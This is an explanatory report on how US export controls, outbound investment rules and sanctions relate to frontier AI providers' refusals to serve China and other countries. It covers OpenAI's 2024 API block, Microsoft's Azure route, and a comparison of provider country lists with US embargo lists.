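# US export controls, outbound investment rules and foreign access to frontier AI

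## What the US rules cover and how to tell whether they cause a restriction

Export controls are laws that determine which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country and who may receive them. The United States has used them since 2022 to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China. It also limits American investment in Chinese technology companies and imposes sanctions that bar dealings with particular countries, companies and people. Over the same years, the American companies that build and sell access to the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have refused to serve China and some other markets, usually under their own terms of service.

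Some of these refusals are effects of the controls. But until June 2026, no US export rule stopped any of these frontier AI providers from selling ordinary use of a model to an ordinary business in Shanghai, so a refusal before that date needs an explanation beyond the wording of the rules. The first step in finding one is to establish what the rules cover.

### Chips, weights, access and investment

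Chips are the simplest case because they are physical objects that sellers ship across borders, which is the situation US export rules developed around. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs export controls on civilian technology under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Its detailed rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS grades chips largely by total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power.

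Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the file can run the model without the company that trained it, and the company can no longer cut them off. The EAR can cover sending that file abroad. BIS extended its controls to weights in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme. The Trump administration declined to enforce the scheme, and BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026, as the law firm WilmerHale reported in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The EAR does not cover publicly available software, and by the same principle it does not cover open-weight models, whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download.

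An application programming interface (API) lets one program call on another. API access to a model means using it over the internet while its weights stay on the provider's servers. For example, a customer in Jakarta sends a question to computers in Virginia, which work out an answer and send it back. For a long time, BIS did not consider selling this access an export because the model itself never moves.

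The EAR mostly do not cover a venture fund's purchase of shares in a Beijing start-up, because the fund ships nothing. Such investments instead fall under the Treasury Department's outbound investment rules, which began with an August 2023 executive order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. These rules ban some US investments in Chinese technology companies and require notice of others. They apply to the investor and do not regulate who may use an American model.

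### Export, reexport, transfer and release

Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), any shipment or transmission out of the United States is an export, including an emailed file. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is also an export. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and it counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A release to an engineer who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen, for example, counts as an export to Canada.

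When a company shares controlled technology with a foreign member of its research staff in California, that can count as an export. The American physics laboratory SLAC tells its staff in *Deemed Export* that letting a foreign colleague read specifications may be enough, as may a conversation or hands-on training. US citizens, permanent residents and people with protected status are exempt, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*.

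Two more terms describe what can happen to an item after it leaves the United States. BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country)* (2015) defines a reexport as a shipment from one foreign country to another, or a release of technology or source code in one foreign country to a national of another. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines an in-country transfer as a change in end use or end user within a single foreign country. A data centre in Malaysia can therefore make a transfer without moving its servers, by putting them to a new end use. American-made items stay subject to the EAR no matter how often they change hands.

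Many items that are "subject to the EAR" can be sold without a licence, which is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. To check whether a sale needs one, the seller finds the item's classification number on a control list, then looks up the destination on a country chart. An X where the reason for control meets the country means that a licence is required. Even without an X, the identity of the end user or the purpose of the sale can create a requirement. Many of the AI rules depend on whether a country is in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. The law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, in *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), counts 22 countries within the newest D:5-based rule. The article refers to "super intelligence" chips because US agencies have used that term for artificial intelligence,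 regardless of its capability, since an executive order of September 2026.

BIS can also impose a licence requirement without relying on its lists, by sending a company what lawyers call an is-informed letter, which states that a named export now needs a licence. The letter binds only the company that receives it, not competitors with similar products.

### What a licence application involves

The applicant names the buyer, any intermediaries, the party that will receive the item and the end user, and states the item's classification, quantity and price. The instructions in the eCFR's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 748* also require a specific end use and do not accept vague answers such as "research" or "manufacturing". These requirements suit a shipment of servers to a known address, but they suit an API badly because a provider may have millions of customers whose purposes change from hour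 to hour.

BIS then has nine days to approve the application, announce its intent to deny it, return it or refer it to other departments, chiefly Defense, State and Energy. Those departments have 30 days to recommend an answer. BIS's *Part 750* requires every application to be decided or referred to the President within 90 days of registration. The wait can be longer, because time spent waiting for the applicant to answer questions or checking on the recipient abroad doesn't count towards the limit. An applicant facing denial has 20 days to respond and can appeal afterwards. BIS may revoke a licence without notice. A licence to release technology to a company normally covers that company's regular foreign employees.

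The strictness of a licence requirement depends heavily on the policy officials use to review applications. Under a presumption of denial, the requirement is almost a ban. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from that presumption to case-by-case review. The chips still needed a licence, but the odds of getting one had changed.

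### Why remote use was not an export

BIS (2009) answered a letter asking how the EAR applied to grid and cloud computing, which rent out computing capacity over the internet. It said the service was not subject to the EAR because the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the user. If the provider also sent the customer controlled software or non-public manuals, those would be exports.

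BIS therefore concluded that the provider is not the exporter, because a customer abroad who downloads the results is the main beneficiary of that export. The customer cannot be the exporter either, because an exporter must be in the United States. On this reasoning, the transaction has no exporter. The provider also does not have to ask about a customer's nationality. BIS kept one exception, for anyone who knows that a service will directly assist work on missiles in certain countries, or on chemical or biological weapons anywhere. "Knowledge" here includes awareness of a high probability that the service will do so.

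A second opinion, from January 2011, dealt with cloud companies' foreign technicians, who might see controlled data that customers had stored. BIS reasoned that a provider that is not an exporter cannot make a deemed export. The export lawyer Clif Burns thought this was backwards, because the purpose of the deemed export concept is to treat someone as an exporter even if they have exported nothing in the usual sense (*Once More Unto the Breach*, Export Law Blog, 2011). His objection is a good one, but BIS left the opinion in place.

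BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (November 2014) is the opinion closest to today's AI services. It concerned software that customers use in the cloud without downloading it. BIS applied its 2009 reasoning that no software leaves the country when a foreign user sends data to an American server and gets processed data back. BIS added that there "may be export of technology in this context" and did not elaborate. That reservation matters more for a language model than for the business software of 2014, because a model's answer could contain controlled technical information.

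*What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) cautions that the three opinions answered specific questions on specific facts and were never a full set of rules for cloud computing. An agency can also abandon an opinion more easily than a statute. Companies nevertheless relied on the opinions. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes nearly twenty years of compliance practice based on the view that providing cloud computing is not an export.

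BIS (2025) narrowed that view in May 2025, warning that some activities could need a licence if a company knows that an AI model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in a D:5 country or Macau. These activities include supplying chips to a cloud company that will train such a model, and any support or service by a US person that may assist the training. As worded, the warning could apply to an API provider that knew a Chinese laboratory was training a military-intelligence model on the API's outputs, and the provider could not avoid liability by choosing not to check. The warning did not cover sales to customers with ordinary purposes.

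Congress also acted as if existing law did not cover remote use. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreign persons' remote use of controlled items. Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate version, said that under current law BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreigners train models remotely on American chips. The bill was still not law in mid-November 2026, according to WilmerHale. By then BIS had issued a rule without it on data centres that rent out computing power above 12 million TPP to companies from D:5 countries.

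Until June 2026, the rules for API access were fairly clear. Knowingly helping with weapons or military intelligence could require a licence, but ordinary sales to most foreign customers did not. Then a Commerce Department letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models. The law firm Mayer Brown, in an analysis on Mondaq, called it novel for BIS to treat access to a model as an export.

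### How sanctions differ

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers sanctions, and its rules can forbid a service as such, whether or not any software crosses a border. BIS warned at the end of its 2009 opinion that a cloud provider might still need an OFAC licence for certain destinations or persons. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* argues that an American company with a customer in Iran would, by BIS's logic, export no software to that customer, but would still export a service, in breach of OFAC's rules.

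Sanctions vary in breadth from country to country. For Russia, OFAC's *Determination Pursuant to Section 1(a)(ii) of Executive Order 14071* bans IT consultancy and design services, as well as support and cloud services for enterprise management software and for design and manufacturing software. The ban covers software as a service (OFAC, 2024) and applies to US persons wherever they are. A general-purpose chatbot does not obviously belong to either software category, so this determination alone would not account for a provider's complete withdrawal from Russia. Sanctions explain even less in China's case, because they cover many named Chinese companies and people but do not generally ban services to the country.

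### Four ways a control and a refusal can be related

An access restriction is a provider's refusal to serve a country, a nationality or a class of owner. It can relate to a US export control or investment rule in four ways. A control requires the restriction when the law forbids the service and the provider stops for that reason. A provider acts in anticipation of a control when no law forbids the service but it expects a rule or fears liability under an existing one. The control and the restriction have a shared cause when the government and the company respond separately to the same worry, such as military use by China. The restriction has an independent cause when it results from something else, such as the foreign country's own law, the cost of serving a small market, fraud or sanctions. Sanctions are also US law, but if a provider left Iran because of OFAC, a change in BIS's rules would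 not let it return.

| Relation | Does the control forbid the service? | Timing and scope one would expect | If the control ends and nothing else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required by a control | Yes | Starts when the rule takes effect; covers the customers the rule covers | The provider is free to return and has reason to |
| In anticipation of a control | No, or not clearly | Follows a proposal, a warning or a neighbouring rule; often broader than any of them | The provider returns once it trusts the change |
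| Shared cause | No | Follows the event that also prompted the control; either can come first | The refusal lasts as long as the worry |
| Independent cause | No | Follows some other event; covers places the control omits | Nothing happens |

It makes sense to start with the law, because reading it can immediately rule out a legal requirement. A refusal was legally required only if a rule in force that day forbade providing the service to that customer. A chip rule, however strict, does not legally require a company to refuse API access.

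Timing is more useful for ruling out explanations than for proving one. A control cannot have required a refusal that came a year earlier, though the provider may have anticipated the control. A refusal that comes a week after a control is consistent with three of the four relations, and with the fourth if the timing is a coincidence.

The scope of a restriction tends to be more informative about its cause. BIS bases many of its AI rules on where a company is headquartered, so they cover the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm. A provider that blocks internet addresses in China but serves that subsidiary is restricting access on a different basis. If it also excludes countries that no US control singles out, it must have some other reason for excluding at least those countries.

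A provider has an interest in how it explains a restriction. Citing the law shifts blame to the US government, and citing national security may win its favor. Saying that a service is not worth the cost brings no such benefit, so that explanation is more believable. If another American company openly keeps selling the same kind of service to the same customers, the law probably did not require the provider to stop. This test fails if the provider received an is-informed letter, which binds only the company that receives it. If every provider withdraws at once, a shared fear could explain it as well as a shared legal duty.

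The closest thing to an experiment is seeing whether a provider restores access after a control ends. This can take time, since a block may outlast the reason for it if nobody at the company revisits it. Governments also often drop a control because the worry behind it has eased. A provider that refused access because of the same worry will then restore it too, which makes it look as if the control had caused the refusal.

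The law may forbid a provider from serving a country that the provider would have avoided anyway because of fraud. In that case, lifting the ban would not make the service available there.

Suppose an American company sells a translation model through an API and stops serving an invented country, Norland, in March. BIS had begun requiring licences for AI chips going there in January, and the company mentions "evolving US regulations" in its notice to customers. The chip rule does not cover API access, so no control required the withdrawal. The timing is consistent with the company anticipating a wider control, but on the same day it also left neighbouring Estmark, which is under no US control. Both countries had passed laws the previous autumn requiring foreign services to store users' data locally. Two American rivals rented local servers and stayed. A year later BIS drops the chip rule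 and the company does not come back, but it returns within a month when Norland softens its data law. The cause was therefore independent of US controls. If the company had left only Norland, just after Congress took up a bill on remote access, and had returned when the bill failed, the same notice would have been roughly true.

Whether US rules cause a restriction matters to anyone who wants a market reopened. A foreign government that asks Washington to relax a chip rule may get chips, but it won't regain access to a chatbot whose provider left because of fraud. An estimate of what export controls cost American companies will also be too high if it includes sales those companies chose to forgo.

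It also determines where a customer who loses access can complain. Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey write in *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) that after the June 2026 letter, users in allied countries lost their service without warning or contractual remedy. One customer with employees in Canada sued the US government to have the order struck down. If a provider withdraws by choice, the customer has to complain to the company, and the outcome depends on the contract. Customers are worst placed when a provider withdraws in anticipation of a control, because they have no order to challenge in court and, if the terms of service let the provider withdraw at any time, probably no claim against the company either.

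## OpenAI's block on API traffic from China, 2024

On Friday 21 June 2024, the US Treasury published draft outbound investment rules covering Chinese chip, quantum computing and AI companies. The following Monday, developers in China began receiving emails from OpenAI. The emails warned that OpenAI did not support their region and would take additional measures from 9 July to block API traffic from unsupported regions, as Baptista and Mo reported in the Reuters story *Chinese AI firms woo OpenAI users as US company plans API restrictions*. The block began on that date.

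OpenAI said very little about why it was blocking API traffic from China. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Taking Steps to Block China's Access to Its AI Tools* (2024) quotes a spokeswoman who said the company was taking "additional steps to block API traffic" from places where it did not support access. Bloomberg said it was unclear what had prompted the move. Others soon offered explanations, several of which involved the US government.

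### What ended on 9 July

OpenAI had never officially offered its services in China. Its list of supported countries did not include mainland China or Hong Kong when ChatGPT came out, as Lu writes in *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Users there reached ChatGPT through virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a connection appear to come from another country.

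Developers told Lu that over the previous year they could often call the API from Chinese internet addresses without a VPN, although the calls sometimes failed. Lu took the failures as a hint that OpenAI knew about the traffic. *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*, in the newsletter The Batch, likewise reports that OpenAI had enforced its geographic limits lightly. OpenAI ended this tolerance in July. The developers told Lu that OpenAI had only made the barrier official.

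OpenAI told recipients of the emails that they could keep the service by using it from a supported region. OpenAI was therefore judging customers by where their traffic came from, so a Chinese company with servers in Singapore could comply. A year later, Anthropic adopted a test based on who owns the customer.

A location test can also flag developers because of where their users are. In *Identifying API Keys with Traffic from Unsupported Regions*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes repeatedly asking customer support what had triggered the warning. The app ran on Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs code on servers worldwide. Support finally explained that some of the app's traffic, which the developer put at about 5%, had come from China, Hong Kong and Macau before 2 June.

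Newspapers disagreed about how many countries and regions OpenAI supported. Securities Times' *OpenAI will terminate its services to China* (2024) gave 161, while Yicai Global gave 188. The higher figure is safer because a June 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* has 188 entries, and 161 may come from an older version of the list. Some entries may have changed since 2024, because a news report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI To Pull Plug on 'Unsupported' Nations Like China From July 9* (2024) named Saudi Arabia as unsupported, and the June 2026 copy includes it. That copy does not include mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau.

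### Chinese companies court the displaced developers

Chinese AI companies reacted within a day. Baidu offered new users of its Ernie models free migration and 50 million free tokens (the units of text by which providers bill), plus extra tokens to match their OpenAI usage. Alibaba's cloud business offered 22 million tokens. Zhipu AI, a Beijing start-up, offered 150 million, two thirds of them for a lighter version of its main model. Moonshot AI advertised an API compatible enough with OpenAI's for customers to switch in as little as five minutes, according to Global Times' *Observers warn of risks of further 'de-coupling' following OpenAI suspending service* (2024), which put the number of companies with such offers at about ten.

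It is less clear how good the replacements were. Zhipu had said in January that its GLM-4 model reached 90% of GPT-4's capability. Lu was sceptical, since developers who put up with VPNs, paid intermediaries and unstable connections to use OpenAI's models presumably thought the Chinese ones were worse. Some did switch, and an executive at iFlytek, another Chinese AI company, said that use of its API surged after the block. Others turned to models they could run themselves, at that time mostly those of the American company Meta, according to *China is spending billions to become an AI superpower* (2025), a New York Times article republished by The Star in Malaysia.

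### The argument that OpenAI was following Washington

The argument that US policy influenced OpenAI's decision starts from its timing, since OpenAI's emails came three days after the Treasury's draft. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported the two events together and quoted Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University, who said US strategic competition with China was influencing companies' decisions. Zhu also said OpenAI might be protecting its own interests. Chen's *OpenAI to further block access by mainland China, Hong Kong-based developers* cites an unnamed industry insider who went further, saying the block essentially amounted to the United States further restricting China's access to advanced AI.

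Lu also read the block as a sign that export controls were spreading from hardware to software, and suggested that OpenAI "may have just seen the writing on the wall". In January 2024 the Commerce Department had proposed making cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, to stop malicious actors from training models on American servers. In early May a bipartisan group in Congress introduced the ENFORCE Act, which would let the administration control exports of AI models. On 8 May Reuters reported that Commerce was planning export controls on closed-source models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves. All three were better evidence for Lu's reading than the Treasury's draft rule on investors, because they were much closer to OpenAI's business.

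GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* said that no US or Chinese government action had forced OpenAI to block access, but called the decision "likely prophylactic". On that reading, OpenAI acted in anticipation of a government control.

### Problems with the timing

The proposed investment rule is a poor explanation for the block. The draft could have no effect until the Treasury published a final rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New Sheriff in Town* (2024). Even a final rule would have restricted investors, and OpenAI could still have sold API access to developers in China. The draft also named only one country of concern, China, including Hong Kong and Macau, according to Thompson Hine's *U.S. Treasury Department Issues Proposed Rule Limiting Outbound Investments* (2024). OpenAI's block covered every unsupported country, including Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba,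 Syria and Venezuela.

The closeness of the dates is weak evidence that the Treasury's draft rules prompted OpenAI's email. The Treasury had published an outline of the rules in August 2023, and Miller & Chevalier's *Treasury's Proposed Rule Provides Preview of Outbound Investment Regime* (2024) describes the draft as "widely anticipated". The draft of 21 June therefore contained little that OpenAI could not have known ten months earlier. Washington was also producing so many proposals about Chinese technology that spring that an email sent in almost any week would have come soon after one of them.

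Two of the three days fell on a weekend, which left little time to decide on a block, identify the accounts with traffic from unsupported regions and write to them. The forum post also suggests that the work began earlier, because the traffic OpenAI support described dated from before 2 June. But this is one developer's account, and OpenAI could have searched old logs after the Treasury's announcement, so it is weak evidence.

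OpenAI may still have blocked the traffic as a precaution, an explanation that does not depend on the Treasury. If OpenAI expected Commerce to control access to models, it had a reason to stop serving traffic it could see was coming from China. But OpenAI did not give this as its reason, and the evidence for it is circumstantial.

### Reasons of OpenAI's own

OpenAI also had concerns about China that did not depend on any rule. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft identified five state-affiliated groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia that were using OpenAI's services for tasks such as debugging code and writing phishing messages, and closed their accounts. In May, OpenAI reported covert propaganda campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* presents the block as part of the effort against this misuse.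 That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Israel is on OpenAI's supported list and state-backed groups can use VPNs to get around the block.

The other worry was copying, since some Chinese developers were using OpenAI's outputs to train their own models, a practice called distillation. Lu also discusses model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs part of a model by querying it through the API. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had recovered one complete layer from each of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. Lu found little evidence that foreign adversaries were using such attacks, and blocking Chinese addresses would not have stopped a determined attacker. In January 2025, however, OpenAI accused competitors, including Chinese companies, of constantly trying to distil the leading American models. The accusation makes copying a more credible motive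 for the 2024 block, but it came six months later and doesn't prove that motive.

Securities Times reported that people in the industry also wondered whether Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency, was behind the block. OpenAI had announced on 13 June that he would join its board. He had been on the board for less than two weeks, and the newspaper offered no evidence beyond the dates.

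### The Microsoft route

Chinese companies could still buy OpenAI's models from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer. On 25 June, as news of the emails spread, Microsoft published a guide on its official account on the Chinese app WeChat to moving from OpenAI's API to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Applicants had to supply company details or a work email address. The Information's *OpenAI's China Ban Doesn't Apply to Microsoft's Azure China* (2024) cites three customers of Azure's Chinese operation, a joint venture with the local company 21Vianet, who confirmed they had access.

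A Microsoft spokesperson said in PYMNTS's *Microsoft Won't Follow OpenAI in Blocking China's Access to AI Models* that OpenAI "makes its own decisions" and that nothing had changed for eligible customers in China, who used models running in regions outside the country. Microsoft's Hong Kong office gave nearly the same answer about customers there.

Microsoft's continued public sale of access to OpenAI models in China through Azure is the best evidence that US law did not require the block. A business in Beijing that used Azure to query an OpenAI model on a foreign server was doing much the same thing as a developer whose direct access OpenAI had just cut off. An is-informed letter sent only to OpenAI could in theory explain the difference, but nothing suggests that BIS sent one.

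Microsoft's decision to stay in China is also evidence against the precautionary reading, though weaker, since the January proposal on customer identity directly targeted major cloud companies like Microsoft. Lu attributes the difference to incentives. Microsoft had five Azure regions in China and ambitious sales quotas in each territory, while OpenAI was a start-up without quotas and could leave a market more easily. The two companies may have expected the same rules and disagreed about whether China was worth the trouble.

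OpenAI also kept earning money from these sales, because its agreement with Microsoft gave it 20% of Microsoft's income from selling GPT models, according to Liu's *Microsoft to Stop Azure OpenAI Service for Individual Developers in China*. So OpenAI had stopped serving Chinese businesses directly, through accounts that often disguised where their users were, but had not shut them out of its models altogether.

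On 21 October 2024, Microsoft ended access to OpenAI models through Azure for individual developers in mainland China but kept it open to companies. Microsoft's email to customers cited "local regulatory requirements", Feng reported in *Microsoft closes Azure subscription for individuals to access OpenAI in mainland China*. The word "local" suggests Chinese rules, which would make the restriction independent of US controls.

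Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models to Chinese companies grew quickly. Ford and Hawkins, in *Microsoft makes big AI inroads in China by selling OpenAI models*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, found that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had generally been Microsoft's biggest AI customer in recent years. ByteDance mostly used OpenAI models and was on track to spend more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services. Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI keep the models off servers in China for fear of theft, so customers reach them through places such as Singapore. OpenAI has complained privately that Microsoft does too little to prevent distillation. OpenAI also has less to gain from the sales than before, because the two companies agreed in April 2026 that Microsoft would stop paying it a share of the revenue.

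### OpenAI's policy in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI still blocks direct access from mainland China and decides access by location. In July 2026 it confirmed to the Financial Times that it sold to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, although all three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with alleged ties to the Chinese military. The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* quotes OpenAI as saying, "We don't think nationality alone should decide access." If OpenAI were mainly worried about US military concerns, it would probably have dropped those three customers first.

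OpenAI has become much stricter about copying. In June 2026 it suspended API access for users linked to Alibaba over suspected distillation and reported them to the US government. In late September it disclosed that it had shut down a coordinated campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, the step-by-step working a model produces before its answer. The campaign peaked on 24 and 25 July, with 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 accounts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026).

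A new usage policy, in force since 20 November 2026, explicitly bans using OpenAI's models or their outputs to train competing systems. It also requires OpenAI's prior approval for services that pass users straight through to its models. In 2024, Lu described these services as a common way around the China block, generally cheaper than a VPN and a separate OpenAI account. If OpenAI enforces the approval requirement, it will close a gap that the block left open for more than two years.

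### Which relation fits

No export control required the block, as Microsoft's open sales show. OpenAI may have acted partly in anticipation of new controls, and the discussion of such controls at the time gives this explanation some support. But OpenAI did not lift the block when the Trump administration declined to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. This doesn't rule out anticipation, because Congress was soon considering a bill on remote access, and a cautious company could still have expected new controls.

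The block fits best under shared cause, though anticipation may also have contributed. OpenAI and Washington both worried about what Chinese users might do with American AI, and Ford and Hawkins name theft of intellectual property and harmful use as the fears behind OpenAI's refusal to sell in China. The main doubt concerns distillation, which threatens OpenAI's revenue whether or not it threatens national security. To the extent that OpenAI was protecting its product from competitors, its motive was independent of US controls, but its 2024 statements don't show how much that motive contributed to the decision.

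## Provider country lists compared with US control lists

OpenAI's 2024 block applied to every country missing from its list of supported countries, of which China was the largest. Anthropic and Google also publish lists of supported countries. If US export controls explain these lists, the missing countries should be roughly the ones that US rules target. The three companies should also leave out much the same places, because they are all subject to US law.

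### Two US lists

Country Group D:5, the arms-embargo list behind many of BIS's AI rules, is the natural list to compare with providers' country lists, though it has little to do with AI. BIS copies it from a State Department rule on which countries may not receive American weapons. According to the rule's text on FindLaw, one ground for naming a country is a UN Security Council arms embargo. The list therefore includes Somalia and the Central African Republic, which are not suspected of training frontier models, alongside China and Russia.

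Diplomacy also affects membership. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025) dropped Cambodia in November 2025, citing its pursuit of peace and renewed defence cooperation with the United States. BIS (2026) made the matching change in February. D:5 has 22 members in an August 2026 copy of BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. The State Department updated its country entries again on 18 September, according to Crowell & Moring, but the total was still 22 in November.

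Far fewer countries are under comprehensive US sanctions, which forbid nearly all dealings. They are Cuba, Iran and North Korea. The sanctions also cover Crimea and some Russian-occupied parts of eastern Ukraine, and they covered Syria until 2025.

### The three company lists

The OpenAI and Google lists compared here are June 2026 copies and cover the companies' APIs. Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* is an April 2026 copy and covers the Claude app. The difference between apps and APIs probably matters little, at least at OpenAI, whose *ChatGPT Supported Countries* adds only territories, such as Bermuda and Greenland, to the API list.

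| Country or territory | Position in US rules | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, Iran, North Korea | D:5 and comprehensive sanctions | No | No | No |
| Syria | D:5; comprehensive sanctions until 2025 | No | No | No |
| Belarus, China, Russia | D:5 | No | No | No |
| Venezuela | D:5 | No | No | Yes |
| Afghanistan, Myanmar | D:5 | Yes | No | No |
| Central African Republic, DR Congo, Eritrea, Libya, Nicaragua, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan | D:5 | Yes | No | Yes |
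| Haiti, Iraq, Lebanon, Zimbabwe | D:5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hong Kong | Part of China for export controls | No | No | No |
| Macau | Outside D:5, but many AI chip rules add it by name | No | No | No |
| Ethiopia | Outside BIS's D:5 table; on the State Department's embargo list until May 2026 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mali, Yemen | Outside D:5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kosovo | Outside D:5 | No | No | Yes |
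| The other 168 UN members | Outside D:5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The companies treat small territories inconsistently, so the counts below include only the 193 members of the United Nations. "Embargoed" means in D:5.

| | OpenAI, June 2026 | Anthropic, April 2026 | Google, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embargoed, not served | 8 | 18 | 9 |
| Embargoed, served | 14 | 4 | 13 |
| Not embargoed, not served | 0 | 3 | 0 |
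| Not embargoed, served | 171 | 168 | 171 |

The companies' exclusions clearly correlate with US arms embargoes, which cover the 22 countries in group D:5. Every UN member that OpenAI or Google leaves out is in D:5, as are 18 of the 21 that Anthropic leaves out. But D:5 is a poor guide to OpenAI's and Google's lists, because both companies serve more than half of the countries in it. Predicting that each company excluded only the D:5 countries would be wrong about 7 countries for Anthropic and 14 for OpenAI. Assuming that each served every country would be wrong about 21 for Anthropic but only 8 for OpenAI.

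The severity of US controls doesn't predict the providers' country lists well either. BIS sorts countries of concern under five headings: national security, nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and arms embargoes. Iraq, Libya and Russia appear under all five and China under four, yet OpenAI and Google serve Iraq and Libya.

A subset of the embargoed countries comes closer to the list of countries OpenAI refuses to serve. The State Department's rule contains special provisions for most embargoed countries, usually exceptions to its policy of refusing arms licences. As the rule stood in late 2025, eight D:5 countries had none: Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela. OpenAI refuses seven of these eight, plus Russia, which has only a narrow exception for government space cooperation. The eight governments are mostly hostile to the United States, and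 a company worried about sanctions, hackers or propaganda would choose nearly the same countries on its own, so the overlap probably doesn't mean that OpenAI consults the arms rules.

The three companies also differ on whether to serve 11 of the 22 countries. Google serves Venezuela but not Afghanistan or Myanmar, while OpenAI does the reverse. General US law applies equally to all three companies, so it can't have required any of them to refuse service in these 11 countries, though a BIS letter to an individual company could have.

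### What the lists leave out

None of the companies gives reasons for excluding individual countries. OpenAI doesn't publish a list of unsupported countries, so readers have to work out which ones are missing. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), which announced its ban on Chinese-owned companies, attributes its regional limits to "legal, regulatory, and security risks". An older Google help page says the company will expand availability in line with local regulations and its own AI principles. These phrases could cover sanctions on Iran, concerns about the Chinese military or the cost of legal advice in Mali, so a country's absence from a list doesn't establish why the company excluded it.

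Mali, for example, is in none of BIS's groups of concern. BIS puts it in Country Group B with Canada and Japan, and OpenAI and Google serve it, so no US control accounts for its absence from Anthropic's list. Mali's military government and long insurgency may be what Anthropic means by security risks, or Anthropic may not have got round to adding it.

Some gaps may be unintentional. Kosovo is missing from two of the lists, perhaps because it has no official code in the international standard that many websites use for country menus. Anthropic's list includes both Herzegovina and Bosnia and Herzegovina, which suggests that someone maintains it by hand.

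OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, as it stood in December 2026, warns subscribers from supported countries that they may be unable to log in while travelling in an unsupported one. OpenAI also blocks customers who pay with a method from an unsupported country, which makes the restriction somewhat wider than the 2024 location test.

### Ethiopia and Syria

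Ethiopia is one of two countries whose status changed recently. In late 2025, the State Department's embargo list included Ethiopia, but BIS's D:5 table did not. Under BIS's own note, the State Department's list takes precedence where the two differ. Claude was unavailable in Ethiopia according to Anthropic's April 2026 list. On 1 May, Addis Insight's *Claude AI Expands Access to Ethiopia* (2026) reported that Claude had officially become available there. On 11 May, the State Department announced the end of the arms embargo (Goren and O'Casey, *From Denial to Due Diligence*, 2026) and gave no public explanation.

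Anthropic therefore entered Ethiopia at least ten days before the embargo ended. The timing is more likely a coincidence. Anthropic might have heard that the change was coming, but nothing suggests it did, and an arms embargo doesn't cover chatbots anyway. If Anthropic had entered two weeks later, the timing would have looked like good evidence that the embargo had kept Claude out.

OpenAI's country lists of May and June 2026 still omitted Syria, although the US Treasury had lifted the comprehensive embargo. *Request to Review and Enable OpenAI Services Access for Users in Syria*, a post on OpenAI's forum, had pointed out the change and asked OpenAI to open the service. In a later thread, *OpenAI availability in Syria*, another user asked why the block continued, and a reply suggested that availability also depends on legal, compliance and operational requirements.

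The embargo was a sufficient reason to refuse Syrian customers while it lasted, but it can't explain refusing them now. A cautious company may be waiting for Syria to also leave Country Group D:5 and the US list of state sponsors of terrorism, although neither listing forbids ordinary API access. Or companies may not have reviewed the old decision, since Syria is a small, poor market and a compliance review costs money.

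### Mainland China

All three companies leave mainland China off their country lists, and China's own rules would keep their chatbots from the Chinese public even without US controls. The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued with six other bodies in July 2023. The measures took effect that August and cover services that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China.

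The measures require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent output that incites people to overthrow the state. A service capable of shaping public opinion must go through a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, officials register chatbots and test the model before its public launch. The CAC had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were not among them.

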